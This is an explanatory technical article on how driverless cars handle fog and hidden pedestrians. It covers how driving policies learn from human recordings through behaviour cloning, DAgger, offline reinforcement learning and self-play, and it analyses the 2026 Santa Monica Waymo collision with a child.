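A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it must respond by itself. It can slow down, pull over in a safe place or decline to start the trip. Remote staff can help with some decisions, but if they rely on the car's sensors, they can't see through fog either.

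The safe speed depends on how far the car can reliably detect an obstacle. If the detection range is d, the reaction time t and the braking rate a, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The table uses a reaction time of half a second, with braking at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road and 3 on a slippery one.

| Detection range | Highest safe speed, dry road | Highest safe speed, slippery road |
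|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 57 km/h |

These speeds leave no margin for error. On a fast road they may also be dangerously slow, because drivers behind could hit the car, and stopping in a traffic lane is worse. A car that enters thick fog on a motorway may have no good option until it reaches an exit, so an operator has to keep cars off stretches where fog is forming before it becomes dense.

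Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a combination of these approaches. Waymo claims that its cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. Heating elements and automated cleaning keep the sensors clear, and the cars reduce their speed and adjust their braking when they detect less grip. Each car also measures the weather and shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in the city.

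Waymo says that it expands service with clear guidelines on when its cars will operate in local conditions. It doesn't state the limits, such as the lowest visibility in which a car may carry passengers, or explain how a car detects that its sensors have become unreliable. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the limits match what the sensors can do. By October 2025, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles.

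In a guide for emergency workers, Tesla describes the Cybercab as operating in moderate rain, fog or snow, UA.News reports. To keep its cars within that range, Tesla needs a measurable definition of "moderate" and a way for each car to detect when conditions exceed it.

Operators can avoid the most predictable weather dangers by suspending service before a forecast storm arrives. But forecasts and weather stations cover wide areas, and fog may fill one dip in the road while the air is clear at the nearest station. The car needs its own degradation detection to recognise that fog. It also has to recognise hazards that remain after the air clears, such as the flooded roads that led to a Waymo recall.

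## How a driving policy learns from human drivers and where the copy breaks down

Even with clear sensor data and a cyclist's exact position, a car can choose badly between following and passing her. Most driving policies learn this judgement from recordings of human drivers. A policy trained by behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use these recordings, can closely match human drivers on each recorded frame and still do much worse once it controls the car. The main reason is that competent drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it.

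### The loss function

Behaviour cloning starts from pairs of a situation s (what the car sensed) and an action a (what the human driver did). The policy is a function f with parameters θ, and f(s, θ) is the action it would take in that situation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual loss for continuous actions such as steering, which is the mean squared difference over all M pairs:

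loss = (1 ÷ M) × sum of (aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ))²

If the driver steered at 5 degrees and the policy gives 3, that pair adds 4 to the sum. If the policy gives 1, it adds 16. Training adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − learning rate × slope of the loss

The loss is an average over frames, so common situations dominate it. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, a small simulator study, Kieto (2026) trained a policy on 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. He balanced the recordings between left turns, right turns and going straight on, but 89 per cent of the training samples still showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. Only 2 per cent of samples involved any braking, so a policy that never braked would be right about the brake 98 per cent of the time. By the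 end of training, the steering and pedal error was still more than twice as large in turns as on straight road. Developers can partly correct for this by giving rare actions more weight in the loss.

The loss also doesn't reflect the consequences of an error. A one-degree steering error adds the same amount to the loss on an empty road as beside a cyclist. The loss doesn't distinguish good human driving from bad, either. Santana points out that people overshoot turns, hesitate and react late, and a perfect copy would do the same.

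### Why the average of two good paths can be a bad one

Suppose a van has broken down in the middle of a wide one-way street. Half of the recorded drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left of its centre line and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. If the policy outputs a single sideways position y, with left as negative, its expected loss is

½ × (y + 1.5)² + ½ × (y − 1.5)² = y² + 2.25

The loss is lowest when y is zero, which means driving straight into the van. Always passing on the left would be safe, but its loss is 4.5, twice as high. Training therefore steers the policy towards the crash, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't change that. If 80 per cent of drivers went left, the loss would be lowest at 0.9 metres to the left, which would probably still hit the van.

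When drivers make different choices in the same situation, sometimes the policy needs only the reason as an extra input. At a junction, people turn left or right depending on their destination, which no camera can show. Developers can add the route to the inputs, either as a command such as "turn left" or as a line of points to follow. This works only if the route is correct. Kieto's software always took the first branch on the map, so before a turn the points sometimes led a different way from the one the recorded car took.

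A route doesn't help with the van, because both ways round lead to the same place. One solution is to divide the possible actions into a fixed list and have the network give each a probability. ALVINN, the 1989 system with 45 directions of travel, had outputs of this type. The usual loss for each pair is then

loss = −ln(probability given to the human driver's action)

A network that gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of 0.69. If it gave each only 0.01 and put the rest on "straight on", its average loss would be 4.6. Training therefore favours the two safe choices, and the car can take either.

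Many recent systems predict several complete paths instead, each with a probability. Developers often train them with the winner-takes-all rule. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) also uses this rule. For each recording, the program finds the predicted path closest to the human driver's and corrects only that one. Suppose the network predicts one path 1.2 metres to the left of the van and another 1.0 metre to the right. If the recorded driver went 1.5 metres to the left, the program moves the left path outwards and leaves the right one unchanged. Recordings of drivers who went right correct the other path, so the two never merge into an average.

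The car must still choose one path and keep to it. If the probabilities are 51 and 49 per cent, a small change in the image can reverse their order, and a policy that takes the likelier path at every frame could swerve back and forth in front of the van. The probabilities also measure how often people chose each path, so the likelier path may not be the safer one.

### How one mistake can lead to more

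Ordinary machine learning assumes that each new example comes from the same source as the training data, whatever the network has predicted so far. A driving policy can break this assumption and cause covariate shift, because its steering affects the next camera image. If it steers slightly too far left, the car ends up closer to the kerb than human drivers usually get. The policy has fewer training examples from that position, so it is more likely to make another error.

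*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the drive. In a simple version of the argument, T is the number of decisions in a drive, and ε is the policy's error rate, measured in situations that the human driver got into. Each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss.

1. As long as the policy has made no mistakes, it is still in situations that the human driver could have reached, so its chance of a mistake at each step averages ε.
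2. The chance of at least one mistake in the whole drive is therefore at most T × ε.
3. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere the training data don't cover, and every later step is bad too. The drive then costs up to T.
4. The expected extra cost, compared with the human driver, is at most T × ε × T, or T²ε.

A system that makes 20 decisions a second makes 1,200 a minute. If ε is 0.0001, or one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the chance of a mistake during that minute is at most 0.12. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would also be 0.12. In the worst case, it is 0.12 × 1,200, or 144. For a two-minute drive, the expected number doubles to 0.24 if mistakes stay isolated, but quadruples to 576 in the worst case.

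The figure of 144 is a ceiling, and it is somewhat too high even for the worst case, because a mistake halfway through the minute can spoil only the second half. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each answer to work out the next. The expected number of mistakes there is

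T ÷ 2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) ÷ (4ε) + ½

With the same T and ε, this comes to about 67. Quadratic growth is therefore possible, and not just a result of a loose proof. But in this artificial example, nothing ever brings the program back to the right answer.

Part of the square also comes from the definition of cost. If cost measures only whether the car crashes during the minute, the total for the drive is at most 1, and step 3 adds nothing. The ceiling is then T × ε, or 0.12, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. A 12 per cent chance of a crash every minute would still be terrible, so a policy with that error rate would have to recover from nearly all its mistakes to drive safely.

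### Why many errors do not grow

Ross and colleagues measure recovery with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human driver takes over immediately afterwards. If the driver can straighten the car within ten steps, u is about 10. If the wrong action has put the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T. They prove that the extra cost is then at most

u × T × ε

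With u at 10, this is 1.2 bad steps a minute instead of 144. However, ε now means the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into. Behaviour cloning measures and reduces errors only in situations the human driver got into, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that this ε is low.

Steering needs a different calculation, because no policy matches a human's steering angle exactly. If every small difference counted as a mistake, ε would be close to 1 and T²ε would be over a million, although a minute can't contain more than 1,200 bad steps. The size of the error matters more, and so does what happens to it afterwards. As a simple model, suppose each decision pushes the car one millimetre to the left and multiplies its existing distance from the lane centre by g:

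new offset = g × old offset + 1 mm

| Value of g | What the policy does with an offset | Offset after 10 seconds | Offset after a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Steers back slightly | 9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.00 | Ignores it | 20 cm | 1.2 m |
| 1.01 | Makes it slightly worse | 63 cm | Off the road (it passes 1.2 m after 13 seconds) |

All three policies make the same small error at every step. If the recorded drivers had kept perfectly to the lane centre, all three would also have the same training loss, because the data would contain no offsets on which to compare their responses. Real drivers wander a little and correct themselves, and these corrections may be among the most useful parts of the recordings.

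The problem can be harmless in an easy setting. Kieto trained a policy with plain behaviour cloning and no special recovery examples, and reports that it drove for hours without a collision or human help. At 20 decisions a second, one hour is 72,000 consecutive decisions. He also saw the car leave the road and steer back onto it.

These are one person's observations. Kieto did not log the runs or count failures, and he proposes a recovery test that he has not yet carried out. The simulated roads had no other traffic or pedestrians. At every step, the policy also received 25 points along the lane centre, calculated from a perfect map and the car's exact position. These points always showed how far off the car was, which makes steering back much easier. Each training recording also began with the car up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees out of line, so the data included some small corrections.

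Behaviour cloning did much worse in *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), which used recordings of real traffic. The best cloned policy had a low error on recorded frames but failed in most of the 1,000 test scenes, even though the recordings last only nine seconds. In one dense scene, the car drove in circles. A car among other vehicles may have no time to correct even one of the small mistakes that lane keeping on an empty road allows.

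### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a training method that Ross and colleagues designed to reduce covariate shift. It collects examples from the situations that the policy itself gets into. The steps are:

1. A human drives, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the car records everything it senses.
3. For each recorded moment, the human gives the action that would have been right, including moments when the car was already in the wrong place.
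4. The developers add these new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the policy drives well enough.

If the first policy drifts towards the kerb, the second round of data contains many views from near the kerb, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back.

Early policies can be dangerous, so the human may make some of the decisions in step 2. For example, the human could make all of them in the first round, then a half, a quarter and an eighth in the next three. Ross and colleagues found that it often worked best to let the policy make every decision after the first round.

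One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off its edges. The policy set the steering five times a second, using only a weighted sum of the pixel values in a 25-by-19-pixel image. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the number of falls did not go down as a human player recorded more laps, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. DAgger used about the same amount of data, one lap per round, but its kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

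A second test, in the game Super Mario Bros., showed a missing situation more clearly. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. Policies that copied it sometimes ran right up to an obstacle and got stuck there, because the expert had never been in that position. A policy trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but it then received the correct action for that position and learned to get out.

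DAgger is harder to use with real cars because an unreliable policy has to drive and a human has to label the results. Labellers struggle to say exactly how far they would have turned the wheel when they can't feel the car respond. Yadav and colleagues think manual labelling is what keeps DAgger from being used on a large scale. The guarantee that Ross and colleagues prove also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly linearly with T, though the racing game needed only fifteen.

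Corrections from safety drivers are a cheaper source of similar data. When a driver takes over because the car has drifted, the next few seconds show how to recover from one of the policy's own mistakes. These recordings leave out most of the moments before the takeover, when the policy was already going wrong but the driver had not yet acted.

DAgger also can't supply information that the sensors lack. If fog hides a pedestrian from the cameras but the human labeller knows she is there, the labeller will write "brake" for an image that looks like an empty road. Training on that label would teach the policy to brake in fog even when the road looks empty, which may be sensible, but it would not teach the policy to detect the pedestrian.

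### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also match human actions for the wrong reason. Suppose a recorded driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds. At 20 frames a second, that is 60 frames of braking out of 1,200. A policy that repeats the previous action would be wrong on only two frames, when braking starts and when it ends, so it would match the driver 99.8 per cent of the time. But if this policy controlled a car that wasn't already braking, it would never brake.

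A neural network that receives the previous action as an input can learn something close to this rule. The driver starts braking because the car ahead shows its brake lights, but the previous action alone predicts nearly all the braking frames, so learning about brake lights reduces the training error very little. Researchers call this causal confusion because the policy treats an effect of the driver's decision as its cause.

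Extra information can thus make a cloned policy worse, even when it is accurate. Removing the brake pedal from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a falling speed also reveals that the car is braking. Developers can't easily remove speed, since the policy needs it to judge how far ahead to start braking. Kieto left past actions out of his policy's inputs but kept acceleration and the last five camera frames.

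A policy trained on human driving may learn that a stationary car should stay stationary, and then remain at a traffic light after it turns green. During a 30-second wait at a red light, 600 frames show a speed of zero and no throttle, and only one shows the driver starting to move.

Accidental cues can be even simpler. Kieto's simulator drew green dots along the lane to help him check the recordings, and the dots appeared in the camera images both during recording and when the trained policy drove. The policy may have learned to follow the dots instead of the road. Kieto lists this among the study's limits and has not yet tested the policy without them.

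Open-loop tests usually fail to expose these shortcuts, because the recording always supplies the human's previous actions. If the recorded car is slowing steadily, a planner can extend that motion for another three seconds and end up close to where the human driver went. A planner that assumes constant speed while the driver brakes gently at 0.5 metres per second squared will be only 2.25 metres off after three seconds, and one that also uses the car's acceleration will be almost exactly right. A planner can therefore score well in an open-loop test on nuScenes, the public dataset used in many of the fusion experiments, even if it receives only the car's own motion and has no camera, lidar or radar data with which to detect pedestrians.

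Closed-loop tests expose the problem at once, because a car that never starts to brake will crash. DAgger can help correct it. When the policy fails to brake, the human labels each of the following frames "brake", even though the car was not braking in the frame before. A policy that repeats the previous action is then wrong on dozens of frames instead of one.

### Recovery examples made from ordinary recordings

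Developers can create recovery examples without letting the policy drive. They take a recording of a car in the middle of its lane, move the car half a metre to the left in the data, and calculate a path that brings it back. According to Kieto, NVIDIA's PilotNet used an early form of this method, shifting and rotating camera images to make the car appear out of position. ChauffeurNet, a 2018 system, similarly altered the car's recorded position.

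The method takes little effort and can produce as many examples as the developers want, but Yadav and colleagues warn that it can create physically impossible situations. If the recording puts the car in the lane centre a tenth of a second earlier, shifting it by half a metre implies that it moved sideways at 5 metres per second. A policy that receives past positions could learn to steer back only after such a jump. A real drift would not contain one, so the policy might not correct it.

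Another method, called DART, adds small random errors to the expert's controls while the expert is driving. The car actually goes slightly off course, and the recording shows how the expert corrects it. This is easy in a simulator, but few companies would want to disturb the steering while someone is driving on a public road.

With either method, developers have to decide in advance which errors to train the policy to correct. A policy trained on sideways shifts may still not respond correctly after braking too late.

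### Adding rewards to recorded driving

Reinforcement learning scores the results of a program's driving, so training can take consequences into account. Guillen-Perez used offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from existing recordings. His score rewarded progress along the route and penalized uncomfortable driving. It also penalized getting within 2.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead, and this penalty grew as the time got shorter.

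From these scores, the program estimates the value Q of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = points now + 0.95 × Q of the next situation and action

Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so points earned two seconds later count for 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of their full value. This is enough for the program to learn that a comfortable action now may lead to hard braking a second later.

Recordings of good drivers contain hardly any swerves into oncoming traffic, so nothing in the data stops the program from giving such an action a high value by mistake. The method that Guillen-Perez used, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty for this:

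penalty = ln(sum of exp(Q) over possible actions) − Q of the human driver's action

Suppose there are only two possible actions, and the program gives the human's action a value of 5. The penalty is 2.1 if the untried action gets a value of 7, but only 0.1 if it gets a value of 3. Training therefore lowers the values of untried actions unless there is good evidence for them, so the policy tends to choose actions that keep it in familiar situations.

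The table shows closed-loop results on 1,000 scenes that none of the policies had trained on.

| Policy | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, simple network | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Behaviour cloning, separate processing of vehicles, lanes and route | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Behaviour cloning, Transformer (attention-based) network | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
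| CQL, same Transformer network | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

With a better network, the cloned policy almost stopped leaving the road but still collided in nearly a third of the scenes. CQL, using the same network and recordings, reduced collisions by a factor of more than seven. Some of that improvement may come from the score, which explicitly marks getting too close to another vehicle as bad, whereas behaviour cloning has to learn this from examples. The results don't show how much CQL's conservative penalty contributed.

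All the policies also received ten points along the path the human driver went on to take. These points would not be available in a real car, and they may reveal things such as which side of an obstacle to pass. Even with this help, the CQL policy failed in almost half of the scenes. The experiment is good evidence that scores can correct some of what imitation gets wrong, but the policy is still far from good enough to use on a road.

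Developers can also obtain the score from the human recordings. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), they train a second network to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving. The policy scores higher when the second network rates its driving as probably human. In Santana's illustration, a human drive gets 0.9 and the policy's first attempt gets 0.3. After an update, the policy gets 0.7, and the second network then trains on the new attempts to get better at distinguishing them from human driving. Developers don't have to label the policy's mistakes or write a list of penalties, but the policy needs extensive trial and error, which is risky in a real vehicle and takes a lot of computing in simulation.

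### Closed-loop training

Yadav and colleagues trained a policy to correct its own mistakes using only human recordings as the reference. Each recording includes six seconds of future driving. The network predicts a path, and the simulated car follows it for two seconds, which usually leaves it slightly away from where the human driver was. The network then predicts again from that new position, and the loss measures the difference between this prediction and the rest of the human's recorded path. The network therefore learns to return to the human's path from the kinds of errors it makes.

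They compared this with ordinary training by testing the same networks in two ways, planning once for all six seconds and replanning every half-second. On nuScenes, the two types of training gave nearly the same results when each network planned only once, with collisions in about 3 per cent of cases and the car off the road in about 1 per cent. The half-second results matter more because a real car has to replan many times a second.

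| Dataset | Collisions, ordinary training | Collisions, closed-loop training | Off the road, ordinary | Off the road, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario (busy junctions) | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

With ordinary training on nuScenes, planning more often raised the off-road rate from about 1 per cent to 5.65 per cent, even though the network got fresh information each time. Each new plan started from a position that the network's own earlier errors had produced, so the errors compounded. An open-loop test of a single plan would have missed this effect. Closed-loop training removed about two-thirds of the off-road cases on nuScenes, but only a tenth on Argoverse 2.

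A network can reduce the loss on the second plan either by improving that plan or by changing the first one so that the car ends up somewhere easier to plan from. When Yadav and colleagues allowed both, each network did best at the planning interval it had trained with and worse at others. When they blocked the second option, the network had to learn to correct its errors, and what it learned at two-second intervals carried over to half-second ones.

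Their tests used recorded positions of road users instead of raw sensor data, so they leave out perception errors. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and did not respond to the car. The researchers tried to make them respond, but they still mostly repeated the recording because the program fixed where they had to end up. A collision rate of 3 per cent in six seconds would also be far too high for a real car. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more informative than the rates themselves.

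### Self-play

The most radical solution is to stop copying people. In self-play, copies of one policy control many or all of the vehicles in a simulation. Each copy earns points for reaching its destination and loses them for collisions, leaving the road or breaking traffic rules. The vehicles crash constantly at first, but they learn to avoid one another as training favours the actions that scored better. Gigaflow, a 2025 project, trained a driving policy this way. CaRL, another 2025 system, also uses reinforcement learning, with rewards in place of human examples.

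Self-play avoids several of the problems with cloning. The policy trains in situations that its own actions produce, so it often practices recovering. It has no human actions to average, and a policy that only repeated its previous action would crash and lose points. The simulator can also produce any number of near-collisions without endangering anyone.

The developers must instead assign points to the outcomes of driving. Suppose squeezing past a cyclist saves time worth 2 points and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting her. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, the expected loss is only 1 point, so the policy will learn to squeeze past. If the penalty is 5,000 points, the expected loss is 5 points and the policy will learn to wait. But if the penalty is too high relative to the reward for progress, the policy may learn not to move at all. Yadav and colleagues describe such methods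 as unstable to tune. They also warn that a policy that drives well in simulation often does worse in reality, because no simulator reproduces sensors, tyres and people exactly.

People are probably the hardest part of traffic to reproduce in simulation. In self-play, where copies of one policy drive among each other, the copies can settle on habits that work perfectly between them, such as leaving a gap of 20 centimetres or giving way to whichever car arrives a fraction of a second earlier. A human driver doesn't know those habits and may react in a way that no copy ever did. Recordings of human driving contain the local customs that a self-play policy lacks, which is a good reason to clone human driving first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. The combined policy still has to predict how nearby people will respond to the car, which is much harder in a crowded street.

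## Why dense urban traffic is hard for a learned policy

Crowded streets add three difficulties. Parked and queuing vehicles hide people from the sensors. The road users that the car can detect may move in a huge number of combinations. They also react to the car, so their paths depend partly on what it does. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in San Francisco despite these difficulties, but crash totals don't show which difficulty caused the remaining crashes.

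### Hidden road users and sight distance

A car can be sure of avoiding someone who steps out from behind a parked van only if it can stop within the distance at which she comes into view. At speed v, the car covers v × t during the delay t before its brakes act. Braking at a constant rate a then takes another v² ÷ (2a). At the highest safe speed, the two add up to the clear distance d:

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = d

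Solving for v gives the formula used earlier for driving in fog. With 12 metres of clear view, a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, v is about 11 metres per second, or 40 km/h (25 mph). The table compares that delay with one second, which is closer to what a person might need.

| Clear distance | Highest safe speed, 0.3 s delay | Highest safe speed, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
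| 4 m | 20 km/h (13 mph) | 12 km/h (7 mph) |
| 6 m | 26 km/h (16 mph) | 16 km/h (10 mph) |
| 8 m | 31 km/h (19 mph) | 20 km/h (13 mph) |
| 12 m | 40 km/h (25 mph) | 28 km/h (17 mph) |
| 20 m | 53 km/h (33 mph) | 40 km/h (25 mph) |

The car can also improve its view by moving sideways. Suppose a child stands one metre beyond the end of a parked SUV and half a metre back from the line of its outer side. If the car's sensor passes two metres from that line, it has a clear view of her from

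1 × (1 + 2 ÷ 0.5) = 5 metres

If the car moves out another metre, the distance becomes 7 metres, and the highest safe speed rises from 23 to 29 km/h. This calculation ignores the distance between the sensor and the front bumper.

A child hidden behind a parked car is particularly hard for learned systems to handle, because the perception software hasn't detected the child and the prediction software therefore has no path to forecast. The planner has to allow for people in places the sensors can't reach. It learns this poorly from recordings of human driving, because a driver can pass parked cars too fast hundreds of times without anyone stepping out, and each recording looks like an example of good driving.

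If a car slowed at every gap as though a child were hidden there, it would drive very slowly on most residential streets. The policy therefore has to use indirect signs, such as a school, a crossing guard or a car door that has just opened, to estimate the chance that someone is hidden there.

### The Santa Monica collision

A collision on 23 January 2026 shows how much depends on that estimate. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the collision, which happened in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning. A Waymo car had just dropped off its passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into the next street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road between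 it and the large SUV in front.

The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, causing minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 12 metres before the crash site. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), a copy of Waymo's crash report to the regulator, records that the car was within its operational design domain.

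Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also claims that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, but it doesn't show the calculation.

By a rough estimate using the same delay and braking rate as above, a car needs about 5.9 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, the published speeds, and 6.4 metres to stop. On those assumptions, the Waymo car was about half a metre short of stopping in time, and from 15 mph it would have stopped with more than half a metre to spare.

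Waymo's figure for a human driver corresponds to braking as hard as the car did but about 0.3 seconds later, which would be quick for a person. A driver who took more than 0.8 seconds to start braking would have hit the child at the full 17 mph, so it is plausible that the car reacted faster than most people would.

But this comparison appears to assume that the human driver starts at the same speed, and that assumption matters most here. In the same rough calculation, someone driving at 10 mph could have taken a full second to react and still stopped. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". The document mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which a careful driver might have taken as reasons to slow down.

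NHTSA also asked Waymo for recordings that show the car's planned path beside its predictions for other road users, and for an explanation of how it detects groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the car had already slowed because of the school and the queue. As of its March 2026 account, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

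### Many possible combinations of paths

Even when the car detects every road user, it can't predict with certainty what they will do. If ten road users can each continue, stop or turn, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and each additional road user triples that number.

Many systems have simplified the problem by forecasting each road user separately. If the most likely forecast for each of ten people is right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten forecasts will be right only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). A wrong forecast isn't always serious, because someone walking away from the road may not affect the car at all.

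Separate forecasts cause more trouble when people's choices depend on one another. Suppose a cyclist and a car approach a parked van from opposite directions, and the van leaves room for only one of them to pass at a time. The cyclist goes first in half of the recordings and the car in the other half.

| Outcome | From separate forecasts | In the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist goes, oncoming car waits | 25% | 50% |
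| Oncoming car goes, cyclist waits | 25% | 50% |
| Both go | 25% | Almost never |
| Both wait | 25% | Almost never |

Each forecast is accurate on its own, since each road user goes first half of the time. But multiplying them gives a one-in-four probability that both go at once and collide, which almost never happens, and the automated car behind the cyclist may brake for it. Multiplying also gives a one-in-four probability that both wait, which would leave an empty gap that the automated car might try to use.

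Joint prediction avoids this by forecasting the second road user's movement given the first one's:

P(cyclist goes and car waits) = P(cyclist goes) × P(car waits, given that the cyclist goes)

Here that is 0.5 × 1, or 50 per cent. One way to do this is to have the network predict several complete scenes, each with one path for every road user. Training can then apply the winner-takes-all rule to whole scenes instead of single paths, so that paths that belong together stay in the same scene. Another way is to predict a fraction of a second of movement for every road user, update all the positions and repeat.

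A car that uses joint prediction still doesn't know who will go first at the van. As Rahmani and colleagues point out, an automated car has no direct access to other people's intentions and must infer them from their movements, the surroundings and traffic rules. A network that predicts six scenes also leaves out nearly all of the 59,049 combinations, and the dangerous one could be among those it omits.

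### People who react to the car

Suppose a lorry blocks the car's lane, and the car has to merge into slow traffic in the next lane. The car is 5 metres long and needs 3 metres of clear road at each end, so it needs an 11-metre gap. The gaps in the traffic are only 8 metres. If the software predicts that every driver will keep going at the same speed, it will never find a long enough gap.

A human driver would signal, edge towards the lane and watch the car behind. If that car then drives one metre per second slower for three seconds, the gap grows to 11 metres, but only because the merging driver has started to move.

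Assuming that others will always make room would be more dangerous than waiting. The car should start with a movement that it can still abandon, and use the other driver's response as evidence. For example, suppose half of drivers are willing to give way. Of those, 80 per cent slow down within a second of seeing the car edge over, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. If the driver slows, the probability that he is giving way rises to

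(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89 per cent

If he doesn't slow, it falls to 18 per cent, and the car should move back.

Robotics researchers found the same difficulty in crowds of pedestrians. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) notes that a usable path typically exists.

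*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies growing uncertainty about where pedestrians will be as one cause of robots freezing. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 55 square metres after three seconds. Ten such circles have a larger combined area than a stretch of street 15 metres wide and 30 metres long.

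However, Trautman and Krause argue that the problem has little to do with the individual forecasts or their uncertainty. According to the 2018 paper, too, even perfect individual prediction can't prevent freezing if the planner has no model of how people and the robot cooperate. In the merge, for example, software that knew exactly where every car would be if nobody made room would still find only 8-metre gaps. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, argues for planners that model cooperation, drawing on 488 robot runs.

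The lesson applies only partly to cars. A robot at walking pace may do little harm if someone doesn't step aside, but a car can't take that risk. It can invite others to cooperate, but it must be able to stop if they don't.

### Why replayed traffic misleads

Many closed-loop tests can't measure this kind of cooperation. Rahmani and colleagues criticise popular simulators for moving other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded paths.

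Testing a policy against replayed traffic can make it look better or worse than it is, because the recorded cars don't react to it. If a human driver merged in the recording and the driver behind made room, the car behind slows at the same moment in the replay. A policy that merely waits therefore gets a gap it did nothing to create. If the policy starts to merge two seconds earlier than the human did, the replayed car doesn't slow in response and may hit it. Simulating the other drivers with simple rules can also mislead, because if they always brake for a merging car, even reckless merges succeed.

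Closed-loop training reduced collisions at the busy junctions in Yadav's 2026 tests, but the other vehicles mostly repeated their recorded movements, so this doesn't show that the policy could negotiate with drivers. Short tests also hide freezing, because for the first few seconds a stuck car can look the same as one that is right to wait.

### What a policy represents before a collision

A closed-loop score also doesn't show whether a policy anticipated other vehicles or avoided them by luck. To find out, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers inside three kinds of network in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained one policy by behaviour cloning and another by reinforcement learning. The third network, SMART, predicts the paths of up to 32 vehicles together.

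The recordings were nine-second scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. The researchers kept about 90,000 of more than 400,000 scenes because their simulator couldn't handle traffic lights or overpasses. The study therefore leaves out many of the junctions where dense traffic is hardest. It also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists.

The policies improved on the usual measures with more data, though the cloned policy improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes. The reinforcement-learning policy eventually covered 99 per cent of the distance to its goals, with far fewer collisions than the cloned policy.

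Jeon and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal features and predict which square of a grid around the car a vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. The grid has 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. If a probe does better with the internal features than with the raw input, the network has made information about that vehicle's future easier to extract.

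With more training, the policies got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. Four, three and two seconds before a collision, the cloned policy's features showed only a weak, scattered signal about the other vehicle. The signal became clear only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but the evidence comes from far fewer collisions.

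Recognising a danger one second before impact is usually too late. With a 0.3-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h would still be moving at 32 km/h a second later. But the finding comes only from drives that ended in a collision, so it leaves out cases where a policy recognised a danger early and avoided it. It shows that late recognition accompanies collisions, not that these policies usually recognise danger late.

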